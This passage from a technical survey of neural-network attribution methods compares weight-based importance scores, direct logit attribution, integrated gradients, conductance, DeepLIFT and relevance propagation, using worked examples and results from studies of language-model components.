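Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, reached the opposite conclusion. Fischer argued that most earlier comparisons shared methodological flaws, ran a new simulation designed to avoid them, and found Garson's method preferable to connection weights in every sample. The two-input case suggests one way both results could be true. When an input pushes the output steadily in one direction, opposing routes largely cancel and signed sums do well, but signed sums can miss an input's effect entirely if it changes direction. A score of 0.92 on one family of simulated relationships is therefore weak evidence about a network that has learned a different kind of relationship.

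Kingston and colleagues give an example in which connection weights mislead even though the true relationship is simple. They simulated a time series in which each value depended on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, with coefficients of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5, plus random noise. A network with fifteen lagged inputs and two hidden units predicted the series slightly better than one with only the three real inputs (a root-mean-square error of 0.542 against 0.544), and the two networks' outputs nearly overlapped when plotted. Yet the larger network's highest connection weights, 3.50 and 3.53, belonged to lags 12 and 13, which had no influence on the series, while the largest for a real input was −1.34.

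In a linear network with scores like those, lags 12 and 13 would have dominated the prediction. Since the outputs barely differed, the hidden units' activation functions were presumably suppressing most of the signal from those lags. The score cannot reflect this suppression.

A randomisation test by Olden and Jackson dealt with the problem. The test shuffles the target values to remove any relationship with the inputs, retrains the network many times, and keeps an input only if its real score exceeds 95 percent of the scores from the shuffled data. After several rounds of pruning, Kingston and colleagues were left with the three correct inputs and no hidden units. The remaining weights of 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56 were close to the true coefficients.

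Scores also vary between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. De Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, trained 50 networks of the same design on 858 surveys of bus passengers in Granada, to predict satisfaction from twelve aspects of the service. Most of the networks they trained predicted with an average error under 5 percent, but under the connection-weight method any aspect could score anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the network. When scores were averaged over all 50 networks, connection weights and three other methods all ranked frequency, speed and information as most important, in that order. The sizes of the scores still differed between methods. Cleanliness got 3 percent from one method, 27 from connection weights and 44 from another.

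Averages of this kind pick out useful inputs. In *Null-model Validation of MLP Input Contribution Analysis in Ecology*, Watts and Worner (2006) trained a thousand networks for each of four insect pests to predict, from 135 climate variables, in which of 459 regions the insect had established itself. They ranked the variables by their average contributions under Olden and Jackson's method. New networks given only the top-ranked variables fitted the data better than networks given the same number of random ones, for all four species and at every subset size from 4 variables to 92. The comparison used accuracy on the training data because the aim was to see how the inputs affected learning, so it doesn't show how well the chosen variables would predict new regions.

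An average over many networks, though, describes the prediction problem better than it describes any one network. If 50 equally accurate networks route the same information differently, their average can correctly show which inputs matter but misrepresent how each network uses them.

Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes could check one of their importance scores without using the weights. Their ReLU network forecast weekly radon levels in an underground laboratory from the previous twelve weeks, and both Garson's algorithm and the connection weights method ranked the most recent week as the most important. Repeating that week's value as the forecast gave an error of 11.42, against 10.51 for the network, so most of the network's accuracy was available from that one input. They had no such check for the earlier weeks, where the two methods disagreed about how fast importance declines.

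### Different weights, same function

For ReLU units, part of the variation in weights is completely arbitrary. Multiplying a positive number by 10 before or after a ReLU gives the same result, and negative numbers become zero either way, so

relu(10t) = 10 × relu(t)

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. In the four-unit network, unit 3 has an activation of 3.0 and an outgoing weight of −0.3. Rescaling could turn these into 30 and −0.03, or into 0.3 and −3.0. The weight of −3.0 would be the largest of the four outgoing weights in magnitude, but the unit's contribution is −0.9 in all three versions. In such a network, neither the size of an activation nor the size of an outgoing weight is enough to show how much a unit contributes.

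Any weight measure that changes under this rescaling partly depends on the scale that training happened to produce. Suppose hidden unit 1 has incoming weights of 3 from input A and 1 from input B, hidden unit 2 has weights of 1 from A and 3 from B, and both have outgoing weights of 1. The table compares the measures before and after rescaling unit 1 by 10.

| Measure | Before | After | Survives? |
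|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight of unit 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no |
| Sum of A's absolute incoming weights | 4 | 31 | no |
| Garson's share for A, outgoing weights cancelled | 50% | 50% | yes |
| Garson's share for A, outgoing weights kept | 50% | 30% | no |
| Connection weight of A | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Length of unit 1's incoming weights × its outgoing weight | 3.16 | 3.16 | yes |

If the units are ReLUs, the version of Garson's algorithm that corrected the ranking in the dye network fails here. The original version does not, but only because it ignores the outgoing weights. Multiplying the weights along a whole path also works, because the factors of 10 and 1/10 cancel, and it takes account of where the signal goes. In the two-input case, adding the absolute sizes of these products instead of their signed values gives A a gross score of 12 and B a score of 2, so A's contributions no longer cancel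 out.

Gross scores have their own weakness. Adding two identical hidden units with outgoing weights of +5 and −5 leaves the network's function unchanged, because their contributions always cancel, but it raises the gross score of every input that feeds them. The signed connection weights stay the same. No simple sum of weights is both unaffected by such changes and able to detect an input whose routes open at different times.

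Training removes some of the arbitrariness. Many training procedures include *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Rescaling a unit by k changes its part of the penalty to

k² × |incoming|² + |outgoing|² / k²

where |incoming|, which includes the bias if the penalty does, and |outgoing| are the lengths of the two lists of weights. This is smallest when the two lengths are equal. A network trained to the minimum of such a penalty would have balanced units, and a large outgoing weight would then go with large incoming weights. How closely weight size tracks importance in real networks is a question for experiments that remove units.

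Sigmoid and tanh units cannot be rescaled freely, because doubling their input doesn't double their output. But tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), so reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves the network's output unchanged. A negative outgoing weight therefore doesn't show by itself that the signals entering a tanh unit lower the output.

### Labelling a neuron by the words it favours

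In a transformer, a neuron's write vector c has as many entries as the residual stream, and the entries have no obvious meaning one by one. Projecting the vector onto the vocabulary turns it into a list of words. For every token y, one computes

s_y = c · (γ ⊙ U_y)

where U_y is the token's unembedding vector and γ the gain of the final normalisation, and then sorts the tokens by score. The top of the list shows what the neuron promotes when its activation is positive, and the bottom shows what it suppresses. If the top tokens are all names of cities, a researcher may label the neuron accordingly.

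Apart from the divisor σ, s_y is the neuron's outgoing weight to the logit of y, so the projection predicts how the neuron's direct effect is distributed across tokens. It does not predict how often or how strongly the neuron activates, or with which sign.

The sign is a serious problem in models with gated layers. A common form of gated neuron takes two readings of the stream x, with weight vectors g and u, and computes

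a = f(g · x) × (u · x)

before writing a × c. Reversing the signs of both u and c changes nothing, since the two minus signs cancel. Suppose c scores "Paris" at +0.8 and "London" at +0.5, and the activation is −2. Leaving σ aside, the neuron contributes −1.6 to "Paris" and −1.0 to "London". In the reversed version, the scores are −0.8 and −0.5, the activation is +2, and the contributions are the same. One projection suggests a neuron that promotes cities and the other a neuron that suppresses them, yet they describe the same function. Weight decay cannot settle this, because the penalty depends only on squares. Oskin's finding that nearly half the components carrying a prediction in gated models had negative activations is what one would expect if training picks the sign more or less at random.

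The length of a gated neuron's write vector c is arbitrary, as in a ReLU network, because multiplying u by 10 and dividing c by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Ranking gated neurons by the length of c therefore makes sense only after multiplying it by the length of u.

A list of top tokens also needs a baseline. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so some will score far above average even for a random vector. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 50,000 would typically be more than four standard deviations above the mean. A high top score is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is about that token. A coherent set of top tokens is better evidence, but related tokens tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so even a random vector may give high scores to several related tokens.

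For neurons in early layers, the unembedding may be a poor guide to their effect on the output, because much of what they write reaches the output only after later units have processed it. The connection from neuron i to a later neuron j is another dot product, between i's write vector and j's incoming weights. These products show which later units could respond to a signal and in which direction, and therefore which ones might counteract it. Whether they do respond depends on the rest of their input.

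The vocabulary label describes only the direct effect, which can differ greatly from the total effect. Oskin found that even for the direct effect, a write vector alone narrows down the answer very little.

### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

The incoming weights and the write vector of a transformer neuron have the same number of entries, so we can compare their directions. The usual measure is the *cosine*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Changing the length of either vector doesn't affect it. The neuron receives the stream after its layer's normalisation, so we have to multiply the incoming weights by the normalisation's gain before taking the cosine.

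The comparison is simple to interpret for a ReLU neuron without a bias. Let r be the unit vector in the direction of the neuron's incoming weights. Ignoring normalisation, suppose that the stream has a component of 2 along r and that the neuron's activation is also 2.

- With c = 0.5r, the neuron adds 1 along r, and the component grows to 3. The neuron strengthens the signal that it detects.
- With c = −0.5r, the component shrinks to 1. The neuron partly erases the signal.
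- With c at right angles to r, the component stays at 2 and the neuron writes something different in response.

A neuron that detects a feature may serve to weaken that feature. A label based on the inputs that activate the neuron would then suggest the wrong sign for its effect.

In a residual stream with 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2 small, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, so a cosine of −0.3 is more than eight standard deviations from zero. At that cosine, most of the write vector is still perpendicular to the reading direction, and the neuron may have more effect through that part than through the erasure.

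A gated neuron has two reading directions, the gate vector g and a second vector u. Reversing the signs of both u and the write vector c leaves the cosine between u and c unchanged but flips the sign of the cosine between g and c. The sign of a reported cosine between g and c is therefore meaningful only if the researcher has first fixed a convention, such as reversing u and c wherever u points away from g.

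## Adding up signed contributions to one prediction

A score computed from the weights alone is the same for every input, so explaining a single prediction also requires the activations. The simplest way to include them is to multiply each outgoing weight by its unit's activation on that input. Sanger proposed this in 1989 under the name *contribution analysis*. The original version also multiplied by the sign of the target (the output the network should have produced).

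### Contribution analysis

Shultz and Elman report in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks* why Sanger preferred the product of weight and activation to either factor alone. A large weight may contribute little because the sending unit's activation is small, and vice versa. Sanger applied the method to a small version of NETtalk, a network that converts written English into speech sounds. He summarised the contributions with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which replaces many correlated measurements with a few combinations, called components, that capture most of the variation.

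Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* shows that comparing hidden activations without the output weights can mislead, because it treats every hidden unit as equally important. A reading network with 300 hidden units learned to pronounce 2,998 one-syllable words without error, including irregular ones. When Bullinaria grouped words by the similarity of their hidden activations, "give" was grouped with "gibe" and "pint" with "tint", although the words in each pair have different vowel sounds. Multiplying the activations by the output weights for the two vowel sounds and adding up the products separated the words correctly.

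Shultz and Elman's formula for the contribution of unit j to output k on input i is

c = w_jk × a_ij × 2t_ki

where w is the outgoing weight, a the activation and t the target. Their targets were −0.5 and +0.5, so 2t is −1 or +1, and a positive contribution always pushes the output toward its target. They studied networks built by *cascade-correlation*, an algorithm that adds hidden units one at a time and also connects every input and hidden unit directly to the output. Hidden activations give only a partial picture of such a network, but the contributions cover every connection into the output.

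They trained three networks on each version of three problems and ran PCA on the contributions:

- In continuous XOR, the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two numbers is above 0.5. The 100 inputs formed four clusters of 25, one for each combination of high and low. The hidden units shared the work of separating them.
- In arithmetic comparison, the network decides whether a sum or product is greater than, less than or equal to a third number. In the addition networks, one component separated "greater" from "less" and another separated "equal" from "unequal", which was the hidden unit's main role. In the multiplication networks, hidden units also contributed to the distinction between "greater" and "less".
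- In the two-spirals problem, the network decides which of two interlocking spirals a point lies on. The components picked out regions of the spirals in a perfectly symmetrical pattern, but they did not separate one spiral from the other.

The last result made Shultz and Elman question whether contributions should be multiplied by the target's sign. Every point (x, y) on one spiral has a mirror image (−x, −y) on the other. Suppose a unit contributes +2 to the output for a point on the second spiral and −2 for its mirror image on the first. That difference helps the network tell the two points apart. Multiplying by the targets' signs turns both numbers into +2, and the difference disappears. Shultz and Elman also pointed out that a network has no information about the target while it computes an output. But without the sign, one can no longer tell from a contribution whether it helped or hindered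 the correct answer.

Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, dropped the sign from the contributions, but the results for the spirals remained unclear. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, then found a second problem, which was that the earlier analyses had rescaled every contribution to the same variance before applying PCA. Since an outgoing weight is the same for every input, this rescaling removes its size and leaves little more than the activation, which defeats much of the purpose of multiplying the activation by the weight. With the original variances, two components together separated the spirals for all but 22 of the 194 points. In the arithmetic networks, one component now separated "greater" from "less" and another separated addition from multiplication.

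Finding units that oppose an output requires a sign, but the sign can come from the output the network actually gave, as in Bullinaria's definition of contributions. This definition agrees with Sanger's when the network is right. When the network is wrong, a unit that pushed it toward the error counts as a supporter under Bullinaria's definition and as an opponent under Sanger's.

Bullinaria also divides each contribution by their total, including the output's bias. If the ratio is above 1, as it is for unit 1 in the four-unit network (2.4/2.2, or 1.09), removing that contribution changes the answer. In a simple model Bullinaria describes, every input depended on at least one such contribution when the network had the fewest hidden units that could learn the task, but none did when it had more than about 150.

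### Direct logit attribution

The same product works for a transformer, because the final residual stream is the sum of the embedding e and the vectors x₁, x₂ and so on that the components have written. If the divisor σ stays at the value it had on this input, the logit of token y splits into one term per component, with the gain γ and the unembedding vector U_y as before:

logit of y = (γ ⊙ U_y) · e / σ + (γ ⊙ U_y) · x₁ / σ + (γ ⊙ U_y) · x₂ / σ + …

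Adding up the signed contributions to one prediction is called *direct logit attribution*. A neuron's term in the sum is its activation multiplied by its effective outgoing weight, which is Sanger's contribution without the target's sign. LayerNorm's mean subtraction is also linear, and any bias adds another term.

A component can be a layer, an attention head or a single neuron. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also splits each head's term by source token, which is possible because a head's output is a sum over earlier positions. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) divides the terms among features of the readout direction. In one of its examples, the ordinary attribution adds up to 0.04 logits more than the exact margin of 4.31.

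Direct logit attribution grew out of the *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The lens applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, to show which tokens the model would favour if it stopped there. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) describes the lens as reading partial sums of the stream, whereas direct logit attribution reads the individual terms.

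The change in the lens reading across a layer is not the layer's contribution, because the lens divides each partial sum by its own σ. Suppose the stream has a component of 2 along the readout and σ is 1, so the lens gives 2. The last layer then adds 1 along the readout but also writes in other directions, which raises σ to 2. The final logit is 3/2 = 1.5, so the lens reading fell by 0.5 across the layer. Direct attribution divides the layer's 1 by the final σ, which gives a contribution of 1/2 = +0.5.

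### When contributions are called strictly additive

In *ACE*, Yang and colleagues use neuron scores to decide which layers of a language model to edit when a fact changes. In an appendix, they offer a proof that a neuron's contribution to a logit is "strictly additive and independent of other neurons". They write the logit as a fixed base, made up of the embedding and all the attention outputs, plus one term per neuron.

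The proof omits the final normalisation. Both models in the paper, GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, have one, so each neuron's term depends on σ and therefore on everything else in the stream. The proof also treats the attention outputs and the activations as given. This is valid for dividing up a logit that the model has already computed, but the appendix then applies the formula to any set of active neurons, as though switching off the others would not affect the ones that remain. Suppose neuron A adds 1 to a logit and is also the only thing that activates neuron B, which adds 3. A's term in the sum is 1 and B's is 3, but removing A lowers the logit by 4.

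The paper's experiments show this kind of dependence. Its "query neurons" matter because they activate "value neurons" in later layers. When Yang and colleagues disabled the top 100 query neurons from two layers of GPT-J, the number of active value neurons in three later layers fell from 28 to 6, from 16 to 4, and from 33 to 7.

For the log-probability score that *ACE* uses, the appendix derives additivity only as an approximation for small changes:

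score ≈ (1 − P(w)) × Δz_w − Σ P(k) × Δz_k

where w is the target token, P its probability, Δz the change in a logit, and the sum runs over all other tokens k. If a neuron raises only the target's logit by a small amount, its score is 50 times as large when P(w) is 0.5 as when it is 0.99. Since the other neurons help to determine P(w), the score cannot be independent of them.

### Net and gross totals

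Whether a few units "carry" a prediction depends on which total their contributions are measured against. The four units in the earlier example contribute +2.4, +1.2, −0.9 and −0.5. Their net total is 2.2, the positive contributions add up to 3.6, and the gross total, which ignores signs, is 5.0.

| | Share of net | Share of support | Share of gross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 (+2.4) | 109% | 67% | 48% |
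| Unit 2 (+1.2) | 55% | 33% | 24% |
| Unit 3 (−0.9) | −41% | none | 18% |
| Unit 4 (−0.5) | −23% | none | 10% |
| Units needed to reach 90% | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The net share is the most informative about the effect of removing a unit, but it becomes unstable when the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If unit 3's outgoing weight were −1.0 instead of −0.3, the net total would be 0.1 and unit 1's share would be 2,400 percent, even though unit 1 would still contribute +2.4.

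Oskin measured how much this choice matters in real language models. The study covers eighteen of them: six that Oskin trained and twelve from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A component is either one MLP neuron or one of the channels inside an attention head, which makes 46,080 components in the main twelve-layer model. Each component's contribution to the predicted token t is

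κ = a × [ c · (γ ⊙ (U_t − Ū)) ] / ρ

where Ū is the average unembedding vector and ρ is the size of the final stream. The contributions therefore measure how far the components raise the token above the vocabulary's average. Their sum is the net total N, which leaves out the part that comes straight from the embeddings.

The contributions opposing the predicted token totaled a median of seven times N across the eighteen models and twenty times N in the main model. Oskin ranked the components and counted how many it took to reach 90 percent of each total. In the main model, over 115 predictions with a probability of at least 0.3, the median count was 53 for the net total, 11,974 for the supporting total and 23,971 for the gross total.

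Fifty-three is the smallest number of components whose contributions add up to 90 percent of the net total, N. If the opposing contributions add up to 20N, the supporting ones must add up to 21N, so the 53 largest supporters provide only about 4 percent of the support. The remaining supporters add 20.1N and the opponents subtract 20N. These two groups together contribute only 0.1N because they nearly cancel, and that sum could change a lot if half of their components were missing.

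A different weakness of the gross count is that it depends on how finely one divides the model. Counting whole attention heads instead of their 64 channels reduced Oskin's net count from 53 to 24, and merging components can only lower the gross total, because opposite contributions inside a head cancel before the count. The division of a standard attention head into channels is also arbitrary, because one can mix the channels with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the output weights. The head then computes the same function with different channel contributions. Neurons can't be mixed this way because of their nonlinearity.

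### Removing the few and keeping the few

Oskin tested the ranking on each prediction by removing the top component at the position where the model makes its prediction, then the top two, and so on until the answer changed. The answer changed for 73 percent of predictions, and the median number of removals needed for those was 13. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components, up to 128, changed at most 5 percent of predictions.

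The opposite test identifies which components are enough to produce the prediction. Oskin kept a small set, zeroed every other neuron and attention channel at that position, and let the kept components recompute their activations. The model processed the rest of the text normally. To find such a set, Oskin started with components whose removal changed the answer, then added the components that supplied any missing input until the model produced the original token. The last step removed every component that wasn't needed to produce that token. The median set had eight components.

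Zeroing nearly every component also removes support for competing tokens, so Oskin checked how often the model still predicted the token with no components kept. It did so for 12 percent of the 150 predictions, and Oskin excluded those cases. The search succeeded on 115 of the rest. Eight random components reproduced the token for none of those 115, and the eight with the largest contributions did so for only 7 percent. A large direct contribution is therefore a poor guide to which components can produce the token on their own, since many of the top contributors stop working once their inputs are gone.

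Other sets of components can also be sufficient for the same prediction, so the eight are not its only circuit. Searches that began from random components succeeded almost as often, and a fifth of the resulting sets shared no components with the set from the first search. The search also checks every step against the known answer, so it shows that a small sufficient set exists but cannot be used to predict which set that will be.

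The same procedures gave these medians for some of the other models:

| Model | 90% of net | 90% of gross | Removal changes answer | Enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 53 | 23,971 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-2, 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 |
| OPT, 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 14 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral, 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 |

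OPT is the only one of the twelve outside models that uses ReLU, and it has by far the least cancellation. A ReLU version that Oskin trained also had much less cancellation than its counterparts with other activation functions.

Oskin's data also support Sanger's original argument for the signed product. Oskin ranked components in three ways, removed the top 16 under each ranking, and divided the fall in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all the other logits. The ratio was 5.1 when ranking by signed contribution, 3.0 by size of activation and 2.9 by absolute contribution. The absolute ranking did worst because it includes components with large negative contributions, and removing these can raise the token's logit.

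### What a direct account misses

Direct attribution gives all the credit to the component that wrote to the output last. If an early neuron detects the decisive fact and a late neuron converts it into a word, the late neuron gets the credit. In Oskin's main model, the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32 percent of predictions, while removing the top 16 from the earlier half changed 29 percent. To address this, Gao and Gao split the margin exactly and run separate experiments to trace each signal to its source.

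The ranking omits components that act only through others. Oskin looked for them by tracing which earlier components supplied the 53, which ones supplied those, and so on. This gave 736 components in the main model, or 1.6 percent of the total. The share was between 1 and 3.4 percent across the twelve outside models. Gradient methods follow such indirect routes more generally.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists three sources of error in the direct score and ranks them by how much they affect heads in early layers:

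1. The final normalisation changes the size of the scores. At any one step, the factor is about the same for every head, so the ranking is unaffected.
2. Later heads may amplify or cancel what an early head wrote. Cancellation can even give the direct score the wrong sign.
3. Later MLPs may turn an early head's output into the answer, although the output did not point toward the answer when the head wrote it.

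According to the paper, a linear adjustment can in principle correct the first two errors. For later heads, this holds only while their attention weights stay fixed, because the early signal can also change where they attend. The first error also matters more when a head is removed, because σ then changes too, as Baroni and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

The readout is a poor reference for early layers. Oskin compared what components in the middle of the model write with what the later components that read from them respond to. The correlation was −0.02 when the writer was scored through the unembedding and the reader through its own layer's representation of each token, and +0.28 when both were scored through the reader's representation. In the main model, the predicted token was not readable from the stream until layer eight of twelve, so a direct score for a component in layer two mostly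 measures its overlap with directions that the model isn't yet using for its answer.

The ranking also has no natural cut-off. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studied a transformer that finds formulas to fit data, used direct attribution to select the components behind particular operators, with a threshold the paper describes as arbitrary. The selected sets were consistently larger than those found by replacing activations and measuring the result.

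### Is the opposing mass housekeeping?

Oskin argues that most of the opposing contributions have little to do with the answer. On this view, they are a by-product of moving information between layers and keeping the stream organized, and they cancel out supporting contributions of the same kind.

Oskin found evidence against two alternative explanations. The first was that the remaining components prepare information for later tokens. If so, keeping only the components that carry the current prediction should harm later predictions more than the current one. Keeping only these components did a quarter as much damage to the current prediction as keeping a random set of the same size, but the two did almost exactly the same damage to predictions of later tokens, up to 512 tokens ahead.

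The second possibility was that the components suppress rival answers. Oskin collected pairs of positions that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions, so each answer was a plausible rival at the other position. In at least 95 percent of pairs, the components on balance raised the losing answer's score. Removing the eight components that lowered its score most made the losing answer win in only 8 to 26 percent of pairs, and the contributions against it looked no different from those against any other token.

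The positive evidence for housekeeping is weaker. For each layer, Oskin fitted a fixed linear map that uses the state the layer receives to predict the update it adds to the stream. In the main model, replacing a single layer with its map left the prediction unchanged 92 percent of the time. But the map explained a median of 74 percent of a layer's update by length, which is about 55 percent by squared length. The part that the map misses is still about two thirds as long as the whole update.

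A fixed linear map can also oppose the answer. For example, a layer that always halves the stream's component in one direction, and leaves the other directions alone, works against every answer written in that direction. The maps also affect the outcome, since they produced the right token for a quarter of predictions with no components kept. In Gao and Gao's accounting, the late MLPs' contribution moved in the opposite direction when the answer changed, which looks more like a response to the answer than a constant background.

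A large opposing total can arise by chance, without serving any function. If 46,080 contributions had equal sizes and random signs, their net total would typically be about 215 times the size of one contribution, and the gross total would be more than 200 times the net. In Oskin's main model, the gross total is only about 41 times the net. Oskin's tests make it unlikely that most of the opposition is hidden support for another answer, but they don't show that the individual opposing contributions help maintain the stream.

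## Tracing contributions through several layers

Direct attribution cannot credit a unit for a signal that passes through later layers. Assigning this credit requires measuring how strongly the output responds to the unit after the layers in between have processed its signal. The usual measure is the *gradient*, the slope of the output with respect to each activation. *Backpropagation*, which is also used in training, computes this slope for every unit in a single backward pass.

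### Activation times gradient

The simplest score multiplies the two numbers:

score of unit j = a_j × ∂F/∂a_j

where F is the chosen output, usually a logit or a margin. In the last hidden layer the slope is just the outgoing weight, so the score is the contribution from the four-unit example. In a deep ReLU network it is the path sum a_j × S_j.

The scores in a layer add up to the output if the later layers contain only weights and ReLUs. Biases in later layers leave a remainder. If a model divides the residual stream by its length, the scores of the stream's entries must add up to zero, because scaling the stream doesn't change the output. For example, suppose the stream is (3, 4) and the margin is the first entry divided by the length, or 3/5. The slopes are then 0.128 and −0.096. Multiplying each entry by its slope gives scores of +0.384 and −0.384, which sum to 0 although the margin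 is 0.6.

A slope also describes only the effect of small changes around the current activation. Suppose the later layers compute y = min(h, 1) and h is 2. The slope there is 0, so activation times gradient gives 0, even though setting h to zero would lower y from 1 to 0. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) discusses this kind of saturation and points out that the score can also overshoot or have the wrong sign. The table gives one case of each, next to the score from averaging the slope between 0 and h.

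| Output as a function of h | h | Output | Activation × gradient | Activation × average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(h, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| relu(h − 1) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 × relu(h − 1) − h | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

In the last row the unit lowers the output by 0.5, yet the local slope makes it look like a strong supporter.

### Averaging the slope along a path

The last column of the table shows *integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 for a network's inputs. One chooses a baseline, such as a black image, and averages the slope over the straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x:

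score of input i = (x_i − x_i′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i dα, with the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

For min(h, 1), treating h as the input, the slope is 1 as h goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as h goes from 1 to 2. The average slope is 0.5, so the score for h is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Hidden units complicate this, because they don't move in a straight line when the input does. A ReLU unit may stay at zero for most of the path and then rise quickly. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore followed the gradient through the unit y and called the result its *conductance*:

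conductance of y = Σ_i (x_i − x_i′) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂x_i) dα

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over inputs collapses under the chain rule, which leaves

conductance of y = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα

*Neuron Integrated Gradients* computes a hidden unit's conductance by moving the input in small steps from a baseline x′ to x. It multiplies the slope of the output F with respect to the unit at each step by the change in the unit's activation during that step, and adds up the products. The conductances in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′) if every route from input to output passes through that layer. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses each MLP, so the neurons in one MLP layer account for only part of the difference.

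Two variants have since come into use, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how they differ. One of them, *IG-inputs*, follows the same path but multiplies the average slope by the unit's total change. For example, if a unit's activation h stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises steadily to 1, and the output is min(h, 0.5), the slope of the output with respect to h is 1 for the first three quarters of the path and 0 after that. IG-inputs therefore gives 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, although the output rose by only 0.5. Conductance gives 0.5 because it counts the slope only while the unit's activation is changing.

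The other variant, *IG-activations*, keeps the input fixed and moves the activations themselves in a straight line. When one unit moves at a time, the integral equals the change in output from replacing that unit's activation, and these changes generally don't add up to the effect of replacing the whole layer. The scores do add up to that effect when all the units in the layer move together.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception, an image classifier, with 100 images. They scored filters, which are groups of units that apply the same weights at every position in the image. For each image, they silenced the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and correlated the scores with the fall in the winning logit. They repeated the test with other scores, including *internal influence*, an earlier measure that averages the slope but leaves out the unit's own change.

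| Score | Correlation with the effect of removal |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 |

Activation alone therefore barely predicted a filter's effect on the output. Activation times gradient ranked first, which Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute to the test itself, since removing one filter is much like taking one step along the gradient. When they removed filters in order of conductance, the prediction changed after an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 filters were removed. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 of the 100 images.

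Internal influence can also get the sign wrong. If a hidden unit computes −x and the output copies it, an input of 1 gives an output of −1, but the unit's internal influence is positive because the slope from the unit to the output is +1. Dhamdhere and colleagues found such errors in a network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. When measured by conductance, most of that network's filters pushed toward either positive or negative sentiment, but not both.

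### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

*DeepLIFT* avoids the integral by running the network twice, on the actual input and on a reference input. For a unit whose total input changes from z′ to z, it replaces the slope of the activation function f with a ratio:

multiplier = [f(z) − f(z′)] / (z − z′)

DeepLIFT then combines these ratios of output change to input change with the weights, as backpropagation combines slopes, and multiplies the result by the unit's difference from its reference activation. For min(h, 1), with h = 2 and a reference of 0, the ratio is 0.5 and the score is 1, as with integrated gradients. The scores add up to the output's difference from the reference output.

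DeepLIFT has two rules for assigning contributions, Rescale and RevealCancel. RevealCancel treats the positive and negative parts of a unit's input separately. Both rules use the network's internal structure, so scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje consider this a reason to prefer integrated gradients in some cases.

Their experiment favoured DeepLIFT, though. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they reset the 10 percent of neurons furthest from their reference activations and compared the actual change in output with the change predicted from the scores. When DeepLIFT used both rules, its error was 43 percent smaller than that of Neuron Integrated Gradients in the second layer and 8 percent smaller in the first, and it took 15 seconds rather than 564. With the Rescale rule alone, its error was almost the same as that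 of Neuron Integrated Gradients. Multiplying the local slope by the difference from the reference worked equally well here, but the paper advises against relying on this method because of saturation.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output and distributes it backward. Each later unit j passes its relevance R_j back to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them supplied:

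R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj] × R_j

The fractions for each j add up to one, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer when there are no biases. In a ReLU network without biases, this basic rule gives the same scores as activation times gradient. The two methods differ in networks with other nonlinearities, where one has to decide how relevance passes through normalisation, gates and attention.

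### Relevance propagation in a transformer

*RelP*, short for relevance patching, settles those cases by treating the awkward parts of a transformer as constants. Jafari and colleagues developed it in 2025, and Arora and colleagues, who arrived at it at the same time, applied it to single neurons. It works as follows:

1. Run the model normally on the prompt. Record the normalisation factors, the attention weights and, for each gated neuron, the fraction of the gate's input that the gate lets through.
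2. On the way back, hold the recorded numbers fixed. The model becomes a chain of additions and multiplications that still gives the original output on this prompt.
3. Wherever a gated neuron multiplies its two readings of the stream, halve the gradient.
4. Run one backward pass from the chosen margin, and multiply each unit's slope by its activation, or by the difference from its activation on a second prompt.

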